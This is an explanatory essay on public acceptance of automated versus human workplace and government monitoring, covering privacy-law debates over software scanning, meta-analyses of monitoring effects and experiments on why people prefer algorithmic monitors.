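# Public acceptance of automated and human monitoring, and what it implies for AI oversight

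## What automated and human monitoring are, and how reactions are measured

Monitoring is sustained observation of people by someone who has a stake in what they do. Employers monitor staff, schools monitor exams, police forces monitor public places, and companies that run chatbots monitor conversations for signs of misuse. For most of history people did this work, but software now does a large share of it. Some experiments find that people mind being monitored by a program more than by a person, and others find the reverse. These findings conflict partly because "monitoring" covers several separate jobs, each of which a person or a program can do.

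### Four stages and four arrangements

The usual definition of electronic monitoring, from Nebeker and Tatum (1993), is the use of devices to "collect, store, analyze, and report" what individuals or groups do (quoted in Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022, *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*). This leaves out what happens afterwards. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) adds evaluation, in which a person or a program makes decisions based on the analysed data. *The algorithmic management paradox* (Lu, 2026) counts feedback and sanctioning among the managerial tasks that workplaces now hand to software. Together, these accounts give four stages: collecting, analysing, judging and acting.

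When a call-centre agent handles an angry customer badly, either a person or a program can carry out each step of the monitoring. To collect a record of the call, a supervisor can listen in, or a recorder can store every call along with its length. To analyse it, the supervisor can note that the agent interrupted twice, or a program can transcribe the speech and score its tone. Judging is a separate step, since two interruptions may be rude or may be the only way to stop a customer from reading out a card number. The supervisor can decide which they were, while a program can compare the tone score with a threshold. Then a manager can speak to the agent, or the program can lower the agent's bonus without anyone having listened to the call.

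One interviewee in *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of how workers see workplace surveillance, had experienced much of this range. Her first employers collected only call times, waiting times and customer satisfaction. She had since encountered video and screen monitoring, keyloggers (programs that record every keystroke) and AI that scores sentiment. She understood why employers monitored calls for training and liability, but objected strongly to the cameras and keyloggers. She objected mainly to what employers collected, regardless of whether a person or software analysed it.

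With four stages and two candidates for each, there are sixteen possible combinations. Most studies use one of these four:

| Arrangement | Collects | Analyses | Judges | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person alone | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Software with a human analyst | Software | Person, perhaps with software's help | Person | Person |
| Flag and review | Software | Software | Person, for marked items only | Usually a person |
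| Software alone | Software | Software | Software | Software |

In automated monitoring, software collects and analyses the data, and normally no person looks at it. In human monitoring, a person looks at the behaviour or the data and judges it, so software with a human analyst counts as human monitoring. Flag and review is harder to classify because software screens everything and people read only what it marks. It is automated monitoring for everyone whose data the software never marks and human monitoring for the rest, and the people concerned may be unable to tell which group they are in.

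"Human versus algorithm" can thus mean quite different comparisons. In one of Schlund and Zitek's experiments, students brainstormed on a video call while either a research assistant or an account named "AI Technology Feed" watched them, so the comparison was between a person alone and what appeared to be software alone. In another, people imagined a telephone sales job and learned that either a human or an algorithm would analyse a sample of their completed calls. The calls were collected the same way in both conditions, and only the stages after collection differed. In a 2021 experiment by Raveendhran and Fast, as Schlund and Zitek describe it, software did the tracking in both conditions, and either software or a person gave the feedback.

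Mauren Wolff, Cornelia Niessen and colleagues made a still narrower comparison, using scenarios that varied whether managers had access to the data a monitoring system collected. The 886 participants were less accepting of the system when managers had access, according to *Article published* (2025), a notice from the researchers' university, FAU Erlangen-Nuremberg. These studies all concern human and automated monitoring, but each addresses a different question.

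Monitoring also varies in purpose. It is evaluative when someone uses the results to grade, reward or punish the person watched, and developmental when that person receives the results as feedback, without consequences.

Studies of monitoring often use two terms from research on advice and forecasting. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does at least as well. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to give advice more weight when it seems to come from an algorithm than from a person. Neither tendency shows how people feel about monitoring, because someone can trust a program's sales forecast and still hate having it listen to their calls.

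### What researchers measure

The easiest measure is stated acceptance, in which people read about a monitoring system and rate how acceptable they find it. Measures of choice are more demanding because people have to pick between two monitored options or give something up to avoid one. Perceived intrusiveness is how much a person feels that monitoring enters a part of life that should be left alone. Perceived autonomy is how much people feel that their actions under monitoring are their own choice. Schlund and Zitek measured it by asking participants to rate four statements from 1 to 7, including one that the monitoring "made me feel controlled".

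Resistance covers complaining about, avoiding, gaming or leaving a monitored setting, or intending to do so. Schlund and Zitek asked some participants how much they had wanted to criticize, trick or escape the monitoring. They gave other participants a chance to comment on the study and counted how many complained.

Behaviour is the broadest category, including output, errors, honesty and anything else an observer can count, and it needs the most interpretation. Schlund and Zitek also treated a drop in the number of ideas as resistance. In the experiment where they could test this, however, low perceived autonomy predicted complaints but not the number of ideas, so the drop may have had another cause, such as distraction. Results also depend heavily on which behaviour is counted. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* cites a 2020 study in which electronically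 monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed their daily limits on driving hours and more likely to crash.

Perceived legitimacy is the belief among affected people that a monitor has the right to watch and act. Rating scales cannot measure normative legitimacy, which is whether the monitor actually has that right, regardless of what people believe.

People's stated reactions to monitoring can differ from their behavior. Saying they would quit a hypothetical job has no consequences for them, while someone who needs to pay rent may stay for years in a real job whose monitoring they detest, which looks like acceptance to an observer. ITPro's *Workplace monitoring is still out of control* reports that three-quarters of workers whose location is not tracked say they would be unwilling to share it with their employer. Their answers show their attitude to tracking but are a poor guide to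 how many would resign if it began.

Reactions also fade. Cornelius König, a psychologist at Saarland University, told Scientific American that monitored workers may briefly improve their performance and then return to their normal routines. Others change little but still register as active, like the employee in the same article who occasionally taps the keyboard while reading a book at lunch.

### Reading an effect size

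Researchers convert results into effect sizes to compare studies that use different scales. An effect size expresses how large a difference is, not how precisely a study has estimated it, so Morris (2023) holds that it should not depend on the number of participants. The measure d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical distance of individual scores from their average.

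Schlund and Zitek's third experiment gives a worked case. The 60 people under apparent software monitoring averaged 3.91 on the seven-point autonomy scale, and the 57 under human monitoring averaged 4.61. The standard deviations were 1.03 and 0.99, or about 1.01 when pooled. So

d = (3.91 − 4.61) / 1.01 ≈ −0.69,

which the paper, working from unrounded averages, gives as −0.70. Had the scores been twice as spread out, the same gap of 0.70 points would have made a d of only −0.35.

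If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of this size means that roughly three in four people under human monitoring felt more autonomous than the average person under software. The groups still overlap. If one person were chosen at random from each group, the one under software would report more autonomy about three times in ten. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 117 participants. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, runs from −1.07 to −0.32.

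A study's design also affects how d is calculated. In Schlund and Zitek's first study, each of 107 people recalled one episode of each kind of monitoring. The reported d of −0.32 for autonomy is the average gap between the two episodes divided by the spread of the individual gaps, which is slightly different from the calculation above.

Studies that pool many others often report a correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1, instead of d. For two groups of equal size, d = 2r / √(1 − r²), so an r of .10 corresponds to a d of about 0.20.

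### What monitoring does, whoever watches

Any difference between human and automated monitoring comes on top of the effects of monitoring itself. The main evidence on those effects is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by the management researcher Daniel Ravid and colleagues. An early version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), drew on 73 samples with 17,512 people and mainly compared electronically monitored people with unmonitored ones. Two years later, Siegel, König and Lazar pooled 70 samples in a separate analysis.

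| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues (r) | Siegel and colleagues (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | .19 | .11 |
| Job satisfaction | −.02 | −.10 |
| Performance | .05 | −.01 |

The result for stress is the firmest. The two correlations are equivalent to a d of roughly 0.4 and 0.2, and the confidence interval in the Ravid analysis (.15 to .23) is well above zero. The intervals for satisfaction and overall performance include zero. The early version found a small gain in performance on assigned tasks (.11), but Scientific American reports that Ravid's finished 2022 analysis, which covered more than 23,000 people, found no correlation between monitoring and performance. König's *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (2024) reviewed the wider literature and reached similar conclusions. Under monitoring, performance is about the same, strain is slightly higher, and attitudes to the job are slightly worse.

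Although the average correlation between monitoring and satisfaction is near zero, Ravid and colleagues estimated that the true correlation ranges from −.20 to .16 in most settings, so monitoring probably makes some workforces less satisfied and others more. König suggests that opposing effects may cancel each other out. Some of the variation seems to depend on how employers monitor, since Ravid and colleagues found better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

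They also concluded that people find monitoring stressful whatever its characteristics. Their data don't establish this for developmental monitoring, because none of the studies of it that they pooled had measured stress. In a later survey, *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, Siegel, König and Jörg questioned blue-collar workers in 29 German organizations and found that more monitoring went with more stress. They did not find that this link was weaker where workers saw the purpose as developmental or had a say through team leaders or works councils, though a survey of this kind can miss a modest effect.

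This baseline has two limits. First, "electronic monitoring" in these analyses includes both body cameras, whose footage people may watch, and programs that count keystrokes, so the averages mix human and automated monitoring and can't be used to determine which is worse. Second, Siegel and colleagues found that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effects of monitoring at work. This seems plausible for one experiment they mention, in which undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Whether laboratory studies also understate the gap between human and automated monitoring is a separate question.

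### How common AI monitoring at work is in 2026

Reliable figures on how common workplace monitoring is are scarce. The latest representative survey that Siegel and colleagues could cite in 2022 was from 2007, when the American Management Association estimated that about half of the US companies it surveyed monitored employees electronically. For Europe, *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a paper on digital training, cites a study in which more than a quarter of workplaces used data analytics to monitor employees, and 40% of large employers used such technology. ITPro reports an analysis by the company Software Finder in which one worker in five was monitored with an activity tracker.

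Scientific American reports that the world market for employee-monitoring technology is expected to exceed $4 billion in 2026. It also cites a 2022 *New York Times* investigation, which found that eight of the ten largest private employers in the United States tracked the productivity of individual workers. One newer product, Patty, is a chatbot in the headsets of Burger King staff that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, an Associated Press report (Bussewitz, 2026), describes a pharmacist whose employer timed her calls and appointments, then asked in performance evaluations why she took so long with each patient.

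The figures above do not separate workers whose data a manager reads from workers whose data only a program handles. Software may have timed the pharmacist, for example, but the questions came up in an evaluation. Workers often do not know either. New York, Connecticut, Delaware and Maine require employers to give notice of monitoring, but in a state without such a rule, Bussewitz writes, it is difficult to find out. Common programs such as Microsoft Office and Zoom contain tracking features that an employer may have switched on.

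Workers' data can reach outsiders even if their employer never opens the monitoring dashboard. Northeastern University's *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026) found that all nine of the widely used monitoring platforms it examined passed identifying information about workers to third parties.

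## Whether being scanned by software is an intrusion at all

Employees who cannot find out whether a manager reads their messages or only a program scans them have reason to think the answer matters. Some judges and legal scholars go further and hold that a scan nobody reads takes no privacy at all. Their reasoning, the human-observer argument, runs as follows:

1. People lose privacy only when another person learns something about them.
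2. A software scan teaches no person anything.
3. So a scan alone takes no privacy.

The conclusion is about whether automated monitoring intrudes, which is separate from whether people feel that it does. People who feel that a scan intrudes on them are mistaken if the argument is sound, and people who don't mind a scan may still be losing something if it is unsound.

### Posner, Tokson and Boyden

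*Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (Posner, 2005) defended large-scale collection of personal data in December 2005, the month President George W. Bush admitted that he had ordered the National Security Agency (NSA) to listen in on some Americans' communications without court orders. Posner, then a federal appeals judge, wrote that machine collection and processing "cannot, as such, invade privacy" because a computer is not sentient. He added that computers, by sifting the data first, keep most private material away from intelligence officers. That second argument assumes the government will examine the data somehow. Someone who opposes the whole programme would compare the scan with no scan, and would not count it as a gain for privacy.

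Posner was defending a flag-and-review system, in which computers searched for names, addresses and phone numbers that might have intelligence value, and officers read what the computers flagged. The argument that only a human observer can intrude on privacy can't justify the officers' reading, because they do learn something from it. Posner therefore needed a separate defence of that step. He argued that the only valid objection was fear that officials would blackmail or intimidate political enemies, a danger he thought remote.

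In 2011, the legal scholar Matthew Tokson used the argument for the opposite purpose, to protect people from the government. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but under the "third-party doctrine" people lose its protection for information they voluntarily disclose to someone else. Internet users disclose almost everything they do online to service providers. Tokson's *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* argues that users give up no privacy by doing so, because automated equipment processes the information, generally without human involvement. The Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). It held that callers had no protected interest in the numbers they dialled, and declined to rule differently just because the telephone company "has decided to automate".

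Tokson's premise protects users less than it first appears, because if exposure to a machine doesn't reduce their privacy, the government could run its own software over the same data, provided nobody read the results.

Tokson also found, from a survey of internet users and evidence of their behaviour, that they distinguish sharply between disclosing information to people and to automated systems. This is evidence about what people find intrusive. It is unsettled whether it also bears on the legal question, because American courts protect "reasonable" expectations of privacy but have not agreed on what makes them reasonable. In a separate opinion in the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch complained that nobody knows whether the test concerns the privacy people do expect or the privacy they should expect.

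Boyden (2012), in *Can a Computer Intercept Your Email?*, defended a narrower claim about software that scans messages for spam, malware or pirated files and leaves no record of their contents. Boyden argued that such a scan does not "intercept" a message under federal communications privacy law, because interception requires at least the potential for human awareness of the contents. Posner's claim had neither restriction and covered the collection of vast amounts of data, which officers could presumably consult later.

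### Data that nobody has read yet

Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar, called the human-observer argument "technologically naive" in a 2005 post on his blog, Balkinization. He argued that storage was becoming so cheap that a government able to scan everything would also keep everything. Once the software produced a hit, analysts would go back to the database for the context. Balkin compared this with a wiretap that a machine records and an officer plays back later, which everyone agrees is still a wiretap. He added that if the Fourth Amendment didn't apply to searches without a sentient searcher, the government could have robots do all its searching, even in people's homes.

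When Google introduced Gmail, its servers chose advertisements by processing the text of users' emails. A Google executive said that worrying about this was like worrying about your dog seeing you naked, a joke that has often been repeated. *Surveillance by Algorithm*, a 2014 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier on his blog Schneier on Security, rejects the comparison because a dog cannot pass on the details of what it saw. A computer may keep a copy and may alert a person, and the people it watches cannot check whether it does either. The FBI can also order Google to hand over someone's email.

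Schneier mainly objected to the definition in a 1982 Defense Department manual, which counts information as "collected" only once an employee has received it for use. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, compared the NSA's holdings to a library in which officials open very few of the books. Under the manual's definition, the NSA could store and search every American's phone records without having collected anything. Schneier replied that people need not look at the data for this to be surveillance: "the very fact that they even could is what makes it surveillance."

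Defining intrusion as human reading is also awkward for oversight, because it implies that an inspector who checks a scanning programme invades privacy while the programme itself does not. In 2012 two senators asked the NSA how many Americans it had eavesdropped on, and the agency answered, among other things, that finding out would violate those Americans' privacy. The ACLU, a civil liberties organization, suggested that this might be because computers had scanned many records that no human had reviewed, and counting the Americans would have required someone to look at those records.

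Edward Felten, a computer scientist, thought the core of the argument survived these objections. In *Twenty-First Century Wiretapping*, a series of Freedom to Tinker posts written as the NSA's database of phone records became public, he granted that storage creates a risk of misuse, but argued that misuse means a person gets access to the data. He concluded that people are troubled by access by other people, "whether as part of the plan or as unplanned abuse", and that algorithms people could never exploit would be safe. He did not think this helped the government much, since in practice algorithmic analysis and human access go together.

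Storing data can harm people before they lose any privacy, even though a defender of Posner would be right to say that a risk of losing privacy is not itself a loss of it. One harm Felten listed is the strain of wondering how one's calls would look to an official, which begins when the government stores the data and can lead to self-censorship. Wolff, Niessen and colleagues found lower acceptance when managers had access to the data, which is consistent with this.

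Boyden and Balkin agree more than their conclusions suggest. Boyden exempts scans that leave no record, and Balkin's objection is to keeping a record. Both would therefore allow a mail filter that checks a message for viruses and keeps nothing. A workplace system that stores a year of messages falls outside Boyden's exemption, and Balkin's objection applies to it. A manager could turn such a system into human monitoring just by deciding to read the stored messages.

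### Consequences without a reader

Deleting the data does not resolve every objection, because software can act on a scan before anyone reads the result. Schneier points to credit ratings and airport security, where a false match does far more damage than an irrelevant advertisement. The ACLU argues that how much people should care about an invasion of privacy depends on its real-world consequences, much more than on how intelligent the watcher is.

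Felten replied that people who object to a flag are really objecting to the human reading that follows. His reply applies only when a person does read the flagged material. If a program cuts a call-centre agent's bonus over a tone score, the agent loses money even if no person learns anything about them.

Boyden accepts that automated processing can cause harm but denies that the harm is to privacy, and would leave it to other areas of law. This seems right for the bonus. The agent's complaint is that the score was wrong or unfair, and she would have the same complaint about a program that misread sales figures anyone could look up. She needs an accurate score and someone to appeal to, and a rule against scanning would give her neither. Consequences are also a poor test of privacy in general, because a stranger who secretly reads a diary and never mentions it has invaded the owner's privacy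 without any effect the owner could detect.

Boyden's answer is less convincing when the action the software takes reveals what it found. An advertisement for camping equipment beside an email about camping is harmless, but anybody who glances at the screen and sees one for a debt adviser can guess what the email was about. That person has learned something from the scan, even though no employee of the company opened the message.

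### Whether a machine can intrude by itself

So far both sides have mostly assumed that an intrusion must involve a human being. Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, tried to show that machine analysis breaches privacy on any view of what machines are. If the machine understands what it analyses, it breaches privacy as a human reader would. If it does not, a human being has to complete the analysis, and that person breaches privacy. Müller agreed, though, that it would be silly to worry about a phone company's machine that adds up call minutes and prints a bill.

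When software doesn't understand what it scans, the argument that scanning is an intrusion because people complete the analysis applies only to the items the software flags. If a program passes 50 messages out of a million to an analyst, the analyst intrudes on whoever wrote those 50, but nobody has read the other 999,950. Sometimes no person completes the analysis, as when a program blocks a bank card after an unusual purchase.

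Whether a machine that understands what it scans is intruding depends on what understanding is. A person who reads a letter is aware of what it says and can also use it, by remembering it, connecting it with other facts and answering questions about it. Software might be able to use the contents without being aware of them. Posner's remark about sentience makes awareness decisive, which has odd results. By that test, a clerk who reads a medical file and instantly forgets it has intruded, but a program that turns the file into a permanent profile and will answer any question about the patient has not.

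Most practical reasons for wanting privacy, such as fear of blackmail or discrimination, concern how others may use information, and they make a program look like a greater threat than a person. Embarrassment is different because it comes from being seen. Someone caught undressed minds even if the person who saw them will forget it at once, and a camera with no viewer does not see them in that sense. This fits with evidence that people feel less judged by software. The argument that intrusion requires a human observer is therefore more plausible for exposure of the body than for a file of someone's debts and illnesses.

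### Measuring a scan by what it exposes

Some scans are trivial and others come close to reading everything. In *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), Orin Kerr, a law professor at Stanford, proposes a way to tell them apart. Courts could judge the extent of a scan by the size of the database, by the raw output, or by the filter setting, the rule that decides what counts as a match. Kerr argues for relying mainly on the filter setting. In his view, the extent of a scan depends on the information it exposes to human observation, including both what the result states and what an observer can infer from it.

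Suppose a company has stored the two million messages its 10,000 employees sent in one month. To find out who leaked a price list, a security officer runs a narrow filter that returns any message sent to an outside address with that file attached. Later the officer runs a broad filter that returns the name of every employee who wrote to a clinic, hospital or therapist.

| | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
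|---|---|---|
| Messages scanned | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| What the officer receives | Four messages in full | 1,200 names and no messages |
| What the officer learns | Two employees sent out the price list, plus anything else in the four messages | 1,200 employees have probably sought medical care |

The two scans are equal in database size. The narrow one may look worse if judged by raw output, because only the narrow filter returns the text of private messages. The broad scan is much larger by Kerr's measure. It returns only a bare list, but an officer who knows the filter setting can infer something about the health of everyone on it.

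The measure also covers people the scan does not name. After the narrow scan, the officer knows that the other 9,998 employees did not email the price list that month, which is of no interest. But if the officer instead searched for everyone who replied to a union's ballot message and got 7,000 names, the scan would also reveal which 3,000 employees had not replied.

Unlike real filters, these make no mistakes. Felten imagined police who know that a terrorist, Mr. A, is somewhere in Chicago and have recordings of his voice. They propose to run voice recognition on every call in the area and play an analyst only the calls that match. Felten argued that with perfect software this would be hard to object to, and would respect the innocent better than tapping Mr. A's home phone, which a roommate or a plumber might use. But if people in Chicago make ten million calls a day, Mr. A makes ten of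 them, and the software wrongly flags one call in a thousand, the analyst would listen to about 10,000 calls by strangers to find his ten. Müller noted that programs that look for rare and dangerous people must avoid missing them, and so will always flag many innocent people. If the size of a search is measured by how much humans observe, a filter's false alarms make the search larger.

Kerr's measure also has gaps. It applies to one scan at a time, while the company in the example keeps its two million messages and can run a different filter later. Police may need a new warrant to do that, but the Fourth Amendment does not bind private employers. The measure would also count no exposure if software used the 1,200 names to block promotions without showing the names to anyone.

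*Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) predicts that scans with very narrow filters will "whittle down most of the privacy rationales" for constitutional protection, because they avoid many of the usual problems of mass surveillance. But a government that could check every citizen for any offence would still hold enormous power over innocent people, even if it read nothing about them.

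In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court had an opportunity to decide whether what matters is the size of the database scanned or how the filter is set. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant for Google's data on every phone that had been within 150 metres during the hour around the crime. Google scanned the records of millions of accounts and found 19 devices, which two rounds of narrowing reduced to three names, including Okello Chatrie's. He argued that scanning everyone's records made this a general warrant, the unlimited kind that the Fourth Amendment forbids. A federal appeals court had reasoned similarly in a different case in 2024.

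Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, replied that the scan did not search the phones outside the circle. "A digital filter is dumb", he wrote, and checks for a match as a key does in a lock. He also compared the filter to a police dog that sniffs for drugs and does not react. The dog comparison suits a filter that checks whether a phone was near a bank, but it suits other filters less well, because a drug dog reacts to contraband, while an official can write a filter for illness or religion.

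In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the police conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's location data, even though the data covered only two hours. Kerr had argued that there was probably no search. The justices left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid at each step, including the scan of the whole database, so they did not rule on Kerr's measure, but part of their reasoning fits it poorly. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the concern arises because the government "can access all of a cell-phone user's movements", and that picking out a few hours with hindsight does not make the invasion smaller. This is close to Schneier's view that the possibility of looking is what counts.

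### When the software interprets what it scans

The computers that Posner defended looked for names and phone numbers. Heather Mac Donald of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, defended scanning airline passengers' data on similar grounds in a passage the ACLU quotes: "The computer has no idea what those zeros and ones represent." The ACLU's 2012 post describes a much subtler, hypothetical eavesdropper. It hears a person argue fiercely against globalization and works out that the speaker is ambivalent and is taking a radical position among friends for fun. Language models can now attempt this kind of interpretation on any volume of text.

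The claim that no person learns anything from a scan is weaker when the software can summarize what it reads. A keyword filter shows whether a word occurs, but a language model can produce a summary showing that an employee is unhappy with her pay, is applying elsewhere and is worried about her son's health. A manager who reads that summary learns most of what mattered in her messages without opening one. A rule that barred managers from reading the messages but let them read the summaries would protect very little. Kerr's measure handles this case well because it counts the information exposed, in whatever form.

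If nobody reads the summary, the claim still holds, as it did for a keyword filter, because no person learns anything when a program interprets the text. Müller's argument about machines that understand becomes harder to dismiss, though, because a model that can answer questions about someone's correspondence can do much of what understanding lets a human reader do. The model's fluency isn't evidence that it is aware of anything, so people who think privacy depends on awareness have no reason to change their minds.

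Kerr extends his approach to artificial intelligence queries, but the filter setting is harder to establish for them. People can say in advance what a search for one attached file will match, but not precisely what an instruction to find employees who seem disloyal will match, and they often cannot explain a model's individual decisions afterwards either. Waiting to see what a scan turns up would not solve the problem legally because, as the majority in *Chatrie* put it, whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds".

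Intelligence agencies probably face this problem already. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American networks and companies without individual warrants. These include messages that Americans send to those foreigners. The tools for searching this data are largely secret. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the *Texas Law Review*, infers that tools recently approved for the CIA and the NSA resemble a search engine with a built-in language model.

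An ordinary search engine keeps an index of words and the documents that contain them. The kind the note describes also uses a language model to convert each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts an analyst's query in the same way and retrieves the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. An analyst who searches for people planning to flee could find a message saying "we fly on Tuesday and won't be back", even though the query and the message share no important words. The software processes every message for meaning when it arrives, then does nothing more with it until an analyst runs a search.

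The note argues that human observability should be the threshold for judging automated steps like these. "Observable" could mean either that an analyst has seen a message or that an analyst could see it. If an analyst must have seen the message, only query results meet the threshold, and the indexing of millions of messages does not. If it is enough that an analyst could see it, every message meets the threshold once it is indexed. One of the most popular proposals for reforming Section 702 would require officials to get a warrant before querying the data for information about Americans, but would not restrict the indexing.

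## Fear of being judged and the preference for software

People can dislike being monitored by a person because that person may think badly of them, a worry that has little to do with how much the monitoring reveals. Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, based a theory of monitoring on this worry and tested it in five experiments with 3,499 participants. In each, people preferred automated monitoring to monitoring that involved a person.

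### How a watcher's opinion lowers acceptance

Suppose a supervisor listens to a call-centre agent's calls. To avoid seeming slow or rude, the agent behaves in ways the supervisor would approve of, perhaps by reading from the script when a joke would have calmed the customer. She then feels controlled by the supervisor's expectations, so her perceived autonomy falls. She dislikes working that way and becomes less willing to accept the monitoring.

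Raveendhran and Fast cite earlier research in which the mere presence of an evaluator reduced people's sense of autonomy, even though nothing depended on the evaluation. An agent who expects praise is under the same pressure, because she has to conform to earn it.

The reasoning comes from cognitive evaluation theory, an account of motivation by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. According to the theory, people find a situation controlling when it pushes them towards a particular outcome, and informational when it only tells them how they are doing. If software records the agent's calls and reports the figures only to her, nobody is there to think badly of her, so she doesn't feel that pressure. Raveendhran and Fast therefore predicted that people would experience automated monitoring as feedback and accept it more readily. The opposite result was also plausible, and Schlund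 and Zitek later found that people perceived less autonomy under software.

### Choosing a tracker and choosing a job

In Experiment 1, 117 undergraduates chose between two versions of an app, believing that their choice would track them in the laboratory later that week. They read that the app tracked people during standardized tests, recording the time they spent on each question, their errors and how often they left the test to browse the internet. In one version an algorithm analysed the data and gave feedback, and in the other an analyst at the company did. The researchers said that both versions improved performance by 65% and sent feedback by text message, so the students had no reason to expect better advice from one or a phone call from the other. The algorithm was the choice of 79.4% of the students.

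After the laboratory session, students described in their own words how the tracking had felt. Two assistants, who did not know which version each student had used, found mentions of feeling judged in 17% of the answers about the algorithm and 36.4% of the answers about the version with a person. This is weak evidence, because there were only 91 answers and a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in 25 if the versions felt the same. But these students had experienced the monitoring they described, whereas participants in the other four experiments only imagined it.

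In Experiment 2, 215 MBA students compared two job offers with the same pay, benefits, city and industry. Both companies required staff to wear a badge that recorded their time at their desk, their face-to-face contact and how much they spoke in meetings. One company used an algorithm to analyse the data, and the other used a human resources analyst. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated their likelihood of accepting at an average of 3.54 for the company with the algorithm and 2.66 for the company with the analyst. They expected to worry more about other people's opinion of them at the company with the analyst (4.70 against 3.95) and to feel less autonomous there (2.29 against 2.71).

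### How much of the preference comes from judgement

Raveendhran and Fast used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the preference ran through worry and autonomy. For each student, they calculated the difference between the two companies in worry, in autonomy and in willingness to accept the job. If worry about judgement is part of the reason for the preference, students who saw a big difference in worry should also show a big difference in willingness. On average, the students favoured the company with the algorithm by 0.88 points, which the analysis divided as follows:

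| Route from software to acceptance | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Less worry about judgement, without any change in autonomy | 0.32 | 36% |
| Less worry about judgement, which raises autonomy | 0.11 | 13% |
| More autonomy for other reasons | 0.15 | 17% |
| Neither worry nor autonomy | 0.30 | 34% |

The second row is the full chain that the theory describes, and it is the product of three numbers that can be worked out from the published results. Software reduced worry by 0.75 points. Each point less of worry went with about 0.24 points more autonomy, and each point of autonomy went with about 0.62 points more willingness to accept the job:

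0.75 × 0.24 × 0.62 ≈ 0.11.

The 95% confidence interval for this figure runs from 0.07 to 0.19, so the chain is detectable but accounts for only about an eighth of the preference. Worry about judgement matters more than that, because most of its effect does not depend on autonomy. The most likely reason is that being judged is unpleasant even when it does not make people feel controlled.

The analysis can't establish that worry caused the preference. Raveendhran and Fast varied who analysed the data, but they measured worry and autonomy without varying them, and the students rated everything in one sitting. A student who disliked the sound of Company B could have rated it worse on every scale.

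### Changing the purpose, the watcher and the data

People might avoid a human analyst because they take a person's involvement as a sign that the company will act on the results. To test this, Experiment 3 varied both the purpose of the monitoring and who analysed the data. The 1,101 participants, all employed adults in the United States, imagined wearing a badge that recorded their conversations with new staff. Some read that the results would serve only as feedback for their own development, while others read that the company would use the results for business and personnel decisions.

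Acceptance was highest for software with a developmental purpose (3.28) and lowest for a human analyst with an evaluative purpose (2.59). Software with an evaluative purpose (2.91) scored about the same as a human analyst with a developmental one (2.81). Participants therefore still preferred software when the results informed decisions. However, they did not learn who would make those decisions. Many may have pictured an algorithm producing figures and a manager weighing them, so the experiment doesn't test how people react to software that evaluates them and acts on the results without human involvement.

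In Experiment 4, 1,063 participants read either that their company did no monitoring or about a badge that sent data to an algorithm, an analyst in their own company or an analyst at the firm that made the badge. The researchers then asked those who disliked being monitored whether they would quit. On a seven-point scale, intention to quit averaged 3.96 when the data went to the algorithm, 4.29 when it went to the outside analyst and 4.63 when it went to the colleague. This order fits the theory, since a colleague's bad opinion matters more than a stranger's, but the difference between the algorithm and the outside analyst could be due to chance.

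In Experiment 5, 1,003 people imagined a call-centre job with an optional smartwatch that tracked either their work, such as the speed of their calls, or their health, such as heart rate and mood. In both cases they preferred monitoring by software to monitoring by a human, with average acceptance of 3.81 for software and 3.30 for humans. They also trusted the software's feedback more, which explained part of the preference separately from the fear of being judged. People may favour software partly because they expect it to be less biased.

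Experiment 5 also shows that participants expected to feel judged even with software, though less than with a human analyst. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how judged or evaluated they would feel at 5.81 with a human analyst and 5.27 with software.

### A preference between two unpopular options

Experiment 4 measured motivation and intention to quit. In the other four experiments, participants rated how willing they were to accept the monitoring, or the job that came with it, from 1 to 7:

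| Experiment | Software | Software with a human analyst | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: test-taking app | 5.10 | 3.81 | 0.64 |
| 2: job offers | 3.54 | 2.66 | 0.54 |
| 3: badge at work | 3.10 | 2.70 | 0.22 |
| 5: optional smartwatch | 3.81 | 3.30 | 0.27 |

Only the software version of the test-taking app scored above the midpoint of 4. When Raveendhran and Fast repeated Experiment 2 with a third company that did no monitoring, people preferred that company to both of the others, although they still ranked software above the analyst. People in Experiment 4 cared far more about avoiding monitoring altogether than about avoiding a human watcher. At a company without monitoring, 82.4% liked the situation, compared with 47.4% under software and about 41% under either analyst.

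The preference was also larger in Experiments 1 and 2, where each participant saw both options side by side and little else distinguished the two. In Experiments 3 and 5, each participant saw only one option, and the effect was less than half as large. The samples and scenarios also differed, so the difference in design may not fully explain the gap. Still, most employees are in the same position as participants in Experiments 3 and 5, because their employer installs one system and they never see the alternative.

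The "human" version in the experiments was always software plus an analyst, so the experiments don't compare software with a supervisor who checks on employees occasionally, sees little and forgets most of it. The analyst had all the data that software can gather and could also form an opinion of the employee, which may be worse for the employee than software or a supervisor alone.

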